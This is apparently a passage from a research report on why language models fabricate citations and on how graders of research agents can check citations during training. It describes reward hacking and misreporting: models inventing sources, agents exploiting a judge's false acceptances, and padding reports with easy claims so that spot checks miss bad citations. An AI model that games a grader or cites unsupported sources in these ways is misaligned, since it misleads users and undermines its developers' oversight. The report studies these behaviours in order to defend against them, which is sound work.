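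Naboulsi later added three models. The increase in post-trained models stayed at about 40 points, but the difference between the groups shrank to 41.5 points. One of the new models, Qwen2.5-72B, is a base model, but its fabrication rate still rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for citations, and Naboulsi couldn't explain why.

### Was a reward the cause?

One registered prediction failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to raise fabrication most steeply on questions about obscure works, where a real source exists but the incentive to invent one is strongest. With 12 models, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, but the odds of fabrication rose only 9% faster per stage on these questions than on questions about well-known works, which is within the margin of error. With 15 models, the chance was 83%, and the odds rose 7% more slowly on the obscure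 works. Post-training seems to have increased fabrication across question types, which is more consistent with a general habit of citing than with a strategy for hard questions.

Models could also invent citations without being rewarded for fabrication. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that obeys a request for two citations but can't look anything up will invent some. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the cause, but not instruction-following.

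Naboulsi also tested whether a preference model based on four surface features would favor post-trained answers. The features were the number of citations, their format, the plausibility of the author names, and the plausibility of the journals or courts. The model favored the post-trained answer in 86% of 3,600 pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, and Naboulsi concluded that the model was rewarding the number of citations.

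That conclusion is probably right about quantity, but the test provides little evidence about whether plausible details also matter. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything, and each tie counted as half a win. Among the other 48 pairs, the model chose the post-trained answer 38 times. The study also didn't use the reward models that developers had trained with, so the 86% shows only what a crude reward would favor.

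In another experiment, Naboulsi used a simple classifier to look for signs of fabrication in the internal activity of one of the smaller models, Tülu 3 8B, as it wrote each citation. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier would rank the fabricated one as more suspicious 88.6% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The model's internal activity therefore differs between fabricated and real citations, but this doesn't show that the model represents the fabricated ones as false.

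The measured rates are less certain than the comparisons between models. Only Naboulsi labeled citations by hand, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed. On 150 hand-labeled citations, the judge detected 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of those it flagged as fabricated were. The database program had also classified many fabricated citations as real. After the judge rechecked 6,852 citations, the measured effect of asking for citations rose from 33.5 to 47.8 points, and both estimates are large.

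The judge also changed partway through the study. For a stretch of 7,500 citations, the share it judged without checking the web rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%. Its web checking later recovered, but it still called about 50% of citations fabricated. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others, although the tests could have missed a small difference.

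Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would require an experiment that varies the training reward, for example by training one copy of a model with a reward that counts citations and another with a reward that checks them.

### What carries over to research agents

A research agent can look for a real source, so the rates from Naboulsi's models don't apply to it. In Romanov and colleagues' cardiology test, five of the seven agents fabricated no references. Agents' reports more often cite a real page that doesn't support the claim than they invent one. Naboulsi's study didn't measure this problem, because its judge was told to decide only whether the cited work existed.

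The incentive may carry over, though. A reward based on the number of citations, with no check of the cited pages, would favor an agent that cites more pages, even if it never read them. A reward model trained on votes like those in Search Arena might do the same, since users there seemed to reward even irrelevant citations.

### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

Every judge makes mistakes, and many of them do little harm in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders, mostly in mathematics and programming. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a judge's errors are random, the training signal is weaker but still points the right way:

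strength of the signal = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

A judge that rejects 30% of good answers and accepts 10% of bad ones leaves 60% of the training signal. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 72.0% of a set of mathematics problems after training with the grader's verdicts reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct verdicts. But another model's performance collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

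*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) measured the effects of false rejections and false acceptances separately on programming tasks. With both error rates at 5%, the best average test score was 0.892. Raising only the false rejection rate to 50% gave 0.896, raising only the false acceptance rate to 50% gave 0.878, and raising both gave 0.781. Almost every figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

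*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose, and no share was harmless. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong reference answers in that study were the model's own mistakes. The grader was therefore rewarding those mistakes, which is worse than rewarding random ones.

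The most harmful grader errors are those that a model can trigger reliably. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers made a grader accept any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python". Training against this grader reduced the model's share of correct answers to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

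An invented citation could be this kind of trigger for a judge that never opens the sources, because an agent can add one to any sentence. The half-time result suggests that a grader might not have to catch every fake. In the social media example, catching half of the invented studies would lower the average score for inventing them to 75%, the same as for looking for real ones. If the grader caught more than half, looking for real studies would score higher.

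A judge that reads the cited page can be fooled in fewer ways, but an agent could still learn to write the kinds of errors that such a judge sometimes passes, such as slightly overstated claims and citations that are on topic but don't support the claim. The judge's overall strictness matters less here than whether an agent can discover a pattern in its false acceptances.

Error rates measured before training may also understate how often a grader errs during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which a judge without reference answers accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's. A grader could similarly accept more wrong answers as the agent improves during training.

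### Weak and strong judges over a training run

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this process during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using rubric scores as the reward. The tasks didn't involve citations, but the rubrics worked much like those for research reports. They trained one version against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

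A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had started to mark as met and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
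|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15 to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19 to 28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on about five in six medical criteria. By the end, nearly two thirds of the criteria it newly credited were ones the whole panel considered unmet. Its average accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of how it would perform as a reward, because training steered the model being trained toward cases the grader got wrong. Larger models trained against it showed the same pattern.

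Results on a separate medical benchmark support the panel's verdicts, though the panel isn't always right. The model trained against the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the model kept improving until the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something not stated in the answer, and in 29.4% it accepted something related but not specific enough. The last group includes answers that were only on the right topic. Crediting them resembles accepting a citation because the page covers the right subject. The stronger judge made about one seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

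Some problems remained even with a better judge. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original without it. Training had made the answers more complete by the rubric's standards, but less factually correct, relevant and concise. A research agent could go wrong in a similar way if its rubric gave points for every topic covered but didn't deduct any for false claims.

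Running a strong panel throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also tested a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores stopped rising. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, although it doesn't show which criteria the judge marks wrongly.

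### Rewarding evidence that leads to the answer

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), a method designed so that an agent can't earn the reward just by adding citations. It trains agents on hard questions with short answers. An invented example is "Which coastal town made its buses free under a mayor who had rowed for a club founded in 1890?"

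Before training, a language model breaks the question into single facts and lists the hidden entities, which are the things the agent has to identify. Here they are the town, the mayor and the club. There are four facts: the town is on the coast, it made its buses free under the mayor, the mayor rowed for the club, and the club dates from 1890. The reward then takes three steps:

1. A judge checks whether the final answer names each hidden entity. If the agent never names the club, the two facts about it don't count.
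2. The judge checks each remaining fact against the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites. An address the agent never visited or found in a search adds no text, so an invented page earns nothing. The method uses at most 20 cited pages, which stops an agent from gaining by citing hundreds.
3. A program checks whether each supported fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts. Suppose the agent answers "Norhaven", shows that it is on the coast, and correctly describes a rower and a club, but finds no evidence that the rower was Norhaven's mayor. Only the fact about the coast counts, so the agent gets one quarter instead of three quarters.

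The second step pools the text from all the cited pages. It prevents an agent from inventing evidence, but it doesn't check that each citation is attached to the right sentence.

Zhang and colleagues add this evidence score to a reward for the correct answer:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (evidence score ÷ best evidence score in the group)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer gets no reward however good its citations are. If Norhaven is the right answer and the best evidence score in the group is three quarters, the agent with an evidence score of one quarter gets 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8.

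The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent, and of versions that leave out parts of the method, on four sets of search questions.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 16.6% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Full method | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
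| Without step 1 | 16.5% | 23.2% | 50.7% | 46.6% |
| Without step 3 | 15.1% | 20.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% |
| Evidence score also counts for wrong answers | 13.3% | 14.0% | 40.3% | 40.8% |

Training with the full method beat training with the reward for correct answers by 8.0 points on average, and by 6.0 points with a 30-billion-parameter agent. Without step 3, agents learned to find people and places that fitted single facts but had nothing to do with the answer. Their citations were real and supported those facts. Agents can therefore still exploit a reward that checks only for such support. Accuracy also fell on all four sets when the researchers raised the weight of the evidence score from 0.3 to 0.5.

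These figures measure correct answers, not citations. Zhang and colleagues also compared how many facts the 30-billion-parameter agents backed up on BrowseComp questions that all of them could finish. Of about ten facts per question, the agent backed up 6.2 before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training for correct answers alone, and 6.6 after training with CaRR. Rewarding only correct answers seems to have taught the agent to skip some of the checking. The gain from CaRR is small, and part of it could come from learning what the judge accepts.

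The researchers checked the judge by hand on ten answers and agreed with 95.1% of its 164 verdicts about support. But those answers came from the agent before reinforcement learning, so the check can't show whether the agent later learned to exploit the judge's remaining errors. The method also needs questions that divide into known facts with one correct answer, which rules out most open-ended subjects people ask research agents about.

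*ATTRICITE* (2026) prevents fabrication more simply. It trains a small model to find the paper that a published author cited in a given passage, and the model has to choose from papers it has already retrieved. The reward depends only on whether the choice matches the author's, so the model can be rewarded for repeating a citation that was wrong in the original.

### Training an agent that writes reports

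In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent directly on long reports with citations. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate examples, mostly from GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning with rubrics that changed as the agent did. For each question, a language model searched the web and wrote initial criteria. During training, it compared eight of the agent's reports at a time and added criteria for new strengths or faults. The system kept up to five of the added criteria for each question, choosing those that best separated good reports from bad ones.

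When an agent finds a trick that raises its score, developers can change the rubric. For example, Shao and colleagues say an agent might copy retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, much like the trick Gao and colleagues tried on ALCE, and a new criterion can penalize such copying. Shao and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a different fault. Their model sometimes answered a request for a survey paper with Python code, and it did so less often once the rubric penalized it.

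The agent also received a separate reward for citations. A judge scored how well the cited excerpts supported each claim and whether they were relevant, and combined the two into an F1 score. A program checked what share of the citations pointed to excerpts the agent had actually retrieved:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 of the claims + 0.4 × share of citations that point to retrieved excerpts

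The formula implies the following rewards for reports in which every claim needs a citation:

| What the report does | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| Every claim has full support | 1.0 |
| Every claim has only partial support | 0.8 |
| Every claim cites a retrieved excerpt that doesn't support it | 0.4 |
| Every citation points to an excerpt the agent never retrieved | 0 |
| The report has no citations | 0 |

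Under this formula, an agent gains nothing by inventing a source. But citing a real excerpt that doesn't support the claim earns 0.4 more than citing nothing, and a report full of overclaims could earn 0.8 if the judge marked each one as partly supported. The formula is only one part of the total reward, so the table doesn't show how the agent behaved.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and its citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6% on ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark of computer science questions that Hwang and colleagues examined. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged this test, while GPT-4.1-mini had supplied the training reward, so the agent hadn't simply learned one judge's quirks. The two judges may share some weaknesses, though. Hwang and colleagues found that the benchmark's judge was more lenient than researchers who read the same excerpts, so the true figures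 may be lower.

The citation reward's contribution to the improvement is less clear. Shao and colleagues switched the reward off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because it was slow and no longer seemed to help. To test this, they continued training from step 650 to 1,300 with and without it. The overall scores on ScholarQA-CS2 were almost the same, at 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without. These scores combine citations with other qualities, so they could hide a small decline in citation accuracy.

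In the main training run, citation performance did eventually drop, and the researchers switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps. They ran no comparison over that longer period, so something else may have caused the drop. A developer who stops checking citations partway through training should keep measuring them separately, because the overall score can stay good long after the citations start to get worse.

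## What can be checked without redoing the research?

A grader can check quoted facts and many calculations by reading the cited pages. It usually needs a new search to check conclusions drawn from many sources, to check claims that no evidence exists, or to find omissions, and a thorough search can take as much work as the original research. Developers can reduce this work by checking only some of the citations, or by having the agent write so that there is less to look up.

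### Which claims can the cited page settle?

The invented report on free buses in Norhaven could raise five kinds of question, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive to answer:

| What the grader checks | Example | Is the cited page enough? | What else the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quoted fact | The council found a 12% fall in traffic | Yes | Nothing |
| A computed figure | Traffic fell by 2,400 cars a day | Yes, if the page gives the numbers behind it | A recalculation |
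| A synthesis of many sources | Free buses usually cut traffic slightly | Only in part | All the cited pages, and a search for other studies |
| A statement that no evidence exists | No study has measured the effect on cycling | No | A new search |
| An omission | The report leaves out three towns that saw no change | No | The trajectory or a new search |

A program can search the cited page for a quotation, and a judge can compare a paraphrase with the page. At the price of *DEER*'s checker, checking 100 citations this way would cost about 35 cents.

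Checking a computed figure also requires redoing the arithmetic. If the council's page gives 20,000 cars a day before the change and 17,600 after, a program can confirm both the fall of 2,400 and the 12%. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the two counts are comparable, though. Many figures also combine numbers from more pages than a judge can easily read.

To check a synthesis, the judge has to read the cited pages together. Six evaluations of free buses in different towns might together support the conclusion that free buses usually cut traffic slightly, even though no single evaluation could support it alone. But the judge can't tell from those pages whether the towns are typical.

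A single study would refute the statement that nobody has measured the effect on cycling, but a search that finds nothing can't prove it, because catalogues and search engines are incomplete. It is easier to check the trajectory to see whether the agent looked for such a study. If it never searched for anything about cycling, it had no basis for the statement, even if the statement is true.

A grader can also use the trajectory to find some omissions. In the airport report that Yu and colleagues examined, the agent left out a conflicting spending figure, which a grader could find in the trajectory without a new search. The grader would need a new search to find evidence that the agent never came across.

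Some graders leave out the claims that are hardest to check. *DEER*'s program compares only three of its six types of claim with outside evidence, because the other three are structural, internal or otherwise unverifiable. Excluding them is reasonable, but the score then covers only part of the report.

### What can redoing the work cost?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take about 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly software tasks, so these times give only a rough idea of how much work a person would need to repeat a long research task.

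Paying people to repeat such work is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars, or at least $10,000 per attempt.

The task lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly shift the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the 27 hours, the true figure could be between 12 and 62 hours.

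Some long tasks are quick to check. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and a program can often test software in far less time than a person needs to write it. A research report has no such test for most of its conclusions. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found no useful evaluations among those that models designed. An automated judge may therefore be least reliable on the parts of a report that also take a person the longest to check.

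### How much does a spot check find?

A language model can easily read the cited page for every citation. Spot checks matter more when the checker is a person, or an agent that has to search the web. Huang and colleagues' experts took about 25 minutes to check each claim. At that rate, checking 10 claims takes about four hours and 100 takes about 42, longer than METR's 27-hour tasks.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give a formula for the chance that a random check misses every error. For a report with n citations, of which f are bad and b get checked:

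chance of missing all the bad citations = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

Suppose a report has 100 citations and a reader checks 10 at random. If 10 of the 100 are bad, the reader has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If the only bad citation is the one that supports the report's main conclusion, the chance of finding it is 10%.

| Citations checked, out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one of 10 bad citations | Chance of finding a single bad citation |
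|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 10% |
| 25 | 95% | 25% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 50% |

A small sample is therefore a good way to detect a careless agent and a poor way to protect one crucial claim.

Bańka and Chudziak also calculate how much a reader should trust a report that passes. If p is the reader's confidence in the report before the check:

confidence after a pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × chance of missing all the bad citations)

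Suppose half of an agent's reports are flawless and half have 10 bad citations in 100. When a report passes a check of 10 citations, the reader's confidence that it is flawless should rise from 50% to 75%. If the flawed reports have one bad citation each, it should rise to only 53%.

Passing a spot check is also weaker evidence when a report is longer. Bańka and Chudziak built sets of claims from FEVEROUS, a collection of labeled claims, and checked five claims at random in each. A set with two bad claims out of 10 passed 22% of the time. When they added good claims to bring the total to 80, it passed 88% of the time. To go from 50% to 90% confidence that a set has no bad claims, a reader would need to check seven of 10 claims, or 53 of 80, and find none bad.

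The experiment mostly confirms the formula, because the researchers used the labels as a perfect checker and drew every sample at random. But it also shows how an agent could benefit from padding its report. Adding 70 easy, well-supported claims to a report with two bad citations would raise its citation accuracy from 80% to 97.5% and make a spot check less likely to find the errors.

Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose, in line with Leung and colleagues' results, that a judge catches 86% of bad citations and rejects 30% of good ones. In the report with 10 bad citations, checking 10 at random would catch at least one bad citation 61% of the time, compared with 67% for a judge that made no mistakes.

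The false rejections would cause a bigger problem. If the judge's errors are independent, it would reject at least one of the 10 citations it checked in 97% of reports with no bad citations. A developer who failed every report with a rejected citation would therefore fail nearly all of them. Someone needs to recheck the rejected citations before they count against a report.

### How large must a penalty be?

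Spot checks can also discourage bad citations if an agent loses more when a check catches one than it gains when none does. Suppose a grader audits 10% of citations at random and catches 86% of the bad ones it audits. It then catches 8.6% of all bad citations. If a caught citation loses its gain and incurs a penalty, the average value of a bad citation is:

0.914 × gain − 0.086 × penalty

The expected value of a bad citation falls below zero only if the penalty is more than about 10.6 times the gain. With no penalty, a bad citation would keep 91.4% of its value.

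Good citations lose value too. If the audits wrongly fail 30% of the good citations they cover, they fail 3% of all good citations. With a penalty of 10.6 times the gain, a good citation is worth on average:

0.97 × gain − 0.03 × 10.6 × gain = 0.65 × gain

These figures are illustrative, but the formula leads to a less obvious result. Auditing more citations doesn't reduce the average loss to good ones. If the grader audited every citation, a penalty of about 0.16 times the gain would be enough, but a good citation would still keep only 65% of its value. At the smallest penalty that removes the incentive for bad citations, that share depends only on the judge:

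share of value kept = 1 − (share of good citations rejected ÷ share of bad citations caught)

At the error rates in Leung and colleagues' test, a good citation would keep, on average, about 79% of its scoring advantage over a bad one with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, and about 52% with the stricter GPT-OSS-120B. The advantage would be zero if a judge rejected good citations as often as bad ones.

Auditing more citations does make the reward less erratic. When 10% are audited, the agent loses, by chance, 10.6 times as much reward on each of a few good citations as it gains on each of the others, which would add noise to training.

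The calculation assumes that the agent can't predict which citations the grader will audit and that the penalty always applies in full. The second assumption fails under scoring rules with a minimum of zero, such as *DRACO*'s.

### Checking the most consequential claims first

A grader can do better than random sampling if it can tell which claims matter most. Suppose a report has 100 citations, the crucial one is wrong, and the grader checks the 10 it ranks as most important. If the ranking puts the crucial citation in the top 10 in four out of five reports, a perfect checker would find the error 80% of the time, compared with 10% if it checked 10 citations at random.

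Huang and colleagues used this approach to choose which claims their experts should label. They rated each claim's importance to the report's thesis on a five-level scale and set a quota for each level. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from the most important level, 35% from the next and none from the least important. Within each level, they favored claims that an automated checker had marked as unsupported.

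Other researchers have proposed more detailed formulas. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) suggests ranking checks by factors such as a claim's uncertainty and the consequences of an error, divided by the expected cost. It leaves testing to future pilot projects. *Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (2026), a paper on computer predictions of how molecules bind to proteins, proposes a score that weights a claim's impact at 45%, uncertainty at 30% and risk at 25%, then adjusts for cost and feasibility. The paper calls these weights provisional and doesn't use the score to rank anything.

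*CompareDR* comes closer to testing the idea in a grader, because its judge looks up only claims that could affect its verdict. In one case, the judge found that a report used evidence about one system, GoLo, to support claims about different equipment, and lowered the evidence score from 4 to 3. But across 80 comparisons, the judge agreed with human preferences 69 times with lookups and 69 times without, although human preferences are a weak test of citation checking. The lookups also introduced errors, such as when the judge lowered a report's score because it couldn't open a source.

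When a grader chooses which claims to check by importance, the share of bad citations it finds isn't an estimate of the share in the whole report unless the grader corrects for how it chose the claims. An agent in training could also learn to be careless with minor claims if the grader never checks them. A developer could avoid both problems by also checking a random sample of the remaining citations.

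### Does requiring exact quotations make checking cheaper?

A developer can make each claim easier to check by having the agent quote the passage it relied on. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and the judge or reader can read a sentence or two instead of a long page. Kumar and colleagues' results with short excerpts suggest that a judge may do nearly as well with less text, provided the excerpt is the right one.

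*Verifiable by Construction* tested this with 14 models and 222 medical questions. The questions were generated from four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, so the guidelines contained the answers. Each model received the relevant sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a word-for-word quotation after every claim. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for ellipses and small differences in formatting. A judge then read the claim and its quotations, but not the rest of the guideline, and decided whether the quotations supported every point in the claim.

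The table shows seven of the models. The percentages are shares of all the claims each model made. For the third column, another model searched the sections for the missing evidence.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after searching the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
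| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the models could quote accurately, but a genuine quotation often covered only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation supported the aspirin, the dose and the reason, but not the 12th week. A grader that checked only whether quotations were genuine would give Opus a score of 98.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported twice as many of its claims.

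Sentence length explains only part of the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4. Opus wrote longer sentences, which need more evidence, but the gap remains among short claims. Among claims under 25 words with a genuine quotation, the quotation was sufficient for 59.3% of Opus's and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

The missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had received. When a model searched those sections, the share of Opus's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The 85.1% figure may be too high because the same model that searched for the new passages also decided that they filled the gap. A program confirmed only that the passages were genuine.

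The instructions caused some of the failures. They asked for a "SHORT" quotation. When the researchers asked instead for one that supported every point, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotations became about 27% longer. The change didn't help GPT-4.1-mini overall, because the model attached genuine quotations to fewer of its claims.

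The judge's positive verdicts seem reliable. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and both agreed with all 30 that it had marked as fully supported. In most of the cases where they disagreed with the judge, it had been stricter. A different judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter still, passing 29.6% of Opus's quoted claims compared with the main judge's 37.8%.

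Research agents would probably do worse, because they have to find their own sources and the evidence may not exist. A grader would also need a saved copy of each page, since web pages change. Like GopherCite's reward model, the judge in this study received only the quotation, so it couldn't have detected a qualification in the source's next sentence.

### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

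When a research system has several agents, a checker can use the trajectory to find which one introduced an error. If the Norhaven report gives a 12% fall and the council's page gives 2%, the agent that read the page may have copied the number wrongly, or the lead agent may have changed it while writing the report.

Hirsch and colleagues developed a method that works backward from a sentence in the final report. It compares the sentence with what the agent that wrote it had received, in three steps:

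1. A judge looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If there aren't any, or they support only part of it, the agent introduced an unsupported claim.
2. The judge checks whether the supporting passages had citations. If the agent needed uncited material to write the sentence, that counts as a citation error.
3. The judge checks whether the agent kept the necessary citations. If the sentence passes this step too, the method moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and starts again.

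The search ends when the method finds an error or reaches a page from the web. Each step compares a sentence with one agent's input, which is much less text than all the pages the system read. The method uses the copies of those pages in the system's log, so a page that has changed or gone behind a paywall doesn't cause an error. The log also lists the addresses the system retrieved, so a program can rule out invented ones.

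The researchers traced errors in three open systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the lead agent, even though the agents that wrote research notes made mistakes more often. The note-writing agents made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the lead agent. Some of the difference arises because not every note ends up in the report. The method also works backward and stops at the first error it finds, so a mistake by the lead agent can hide an earlier one in the notes.

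Another system, TrajectoryKit, often cited sources for statistics it had invented. Its citations supported only 7.1% of its claims, compared with 28.5% for a third system, MS-Agent. But TrajectoryKit's reports got competitive scores on RACE, which never opens the sources.

Hirsch and colleagues used their findings to make two separate changes to AI-Q. One replaced the research notes with excerpts taken directly from the pages, because only 3.8% of those excerpts had lost important context. The other added an instruction to the lead agent's prompt not to use information without a citation. They tested each change on 50 tasks:

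| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Page excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test the changes on other systems. The added instruction might also raise recall partly by making the agent leave out claims it can't cite. RACE scores hardly moved, so a developer who looked only at RACE would have had no reason to keep either change.

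The tracing method is fairly error-prone. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, it gave the same label as human reviewers 76% of the time. That may be accurate enough to show which agent in a system needs attention, but not to determine whether a particular sentence is wrong. The method also requires the full record of what each agent read and wrote, which someone who has only the report can't use.

### What do these checks leave out?

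Even if every quotation is genuine and every claim matches its source, the agent may have chosen its sources badly. A report that relied only on the Norhaven council's publications could pass all these checks, although the council has an interest in showing that its scheme worked. The trajectory would show whether the agent ignored other pages it found, but not what a different search might have returned.

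Sources can also share an error. If the council's traffic counter was faulty and three later studies used its data, all four sources would give the same wrong figure. The citations would support the claim, and tracing it back would lead to a real page. To discover the mistake, someone would have to notice that the studies used the same data and find an independent measurement. Official sources can share errors too, for example when several pages repeat an outdated medical recommendation.

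Missing evidence is the hardest problem to check for. A second agent researching the same question might find the three towns where free buses made no difference to traffic, but that would mean redoing the research. Even then, the agent would miss those towns if they had never published their results.
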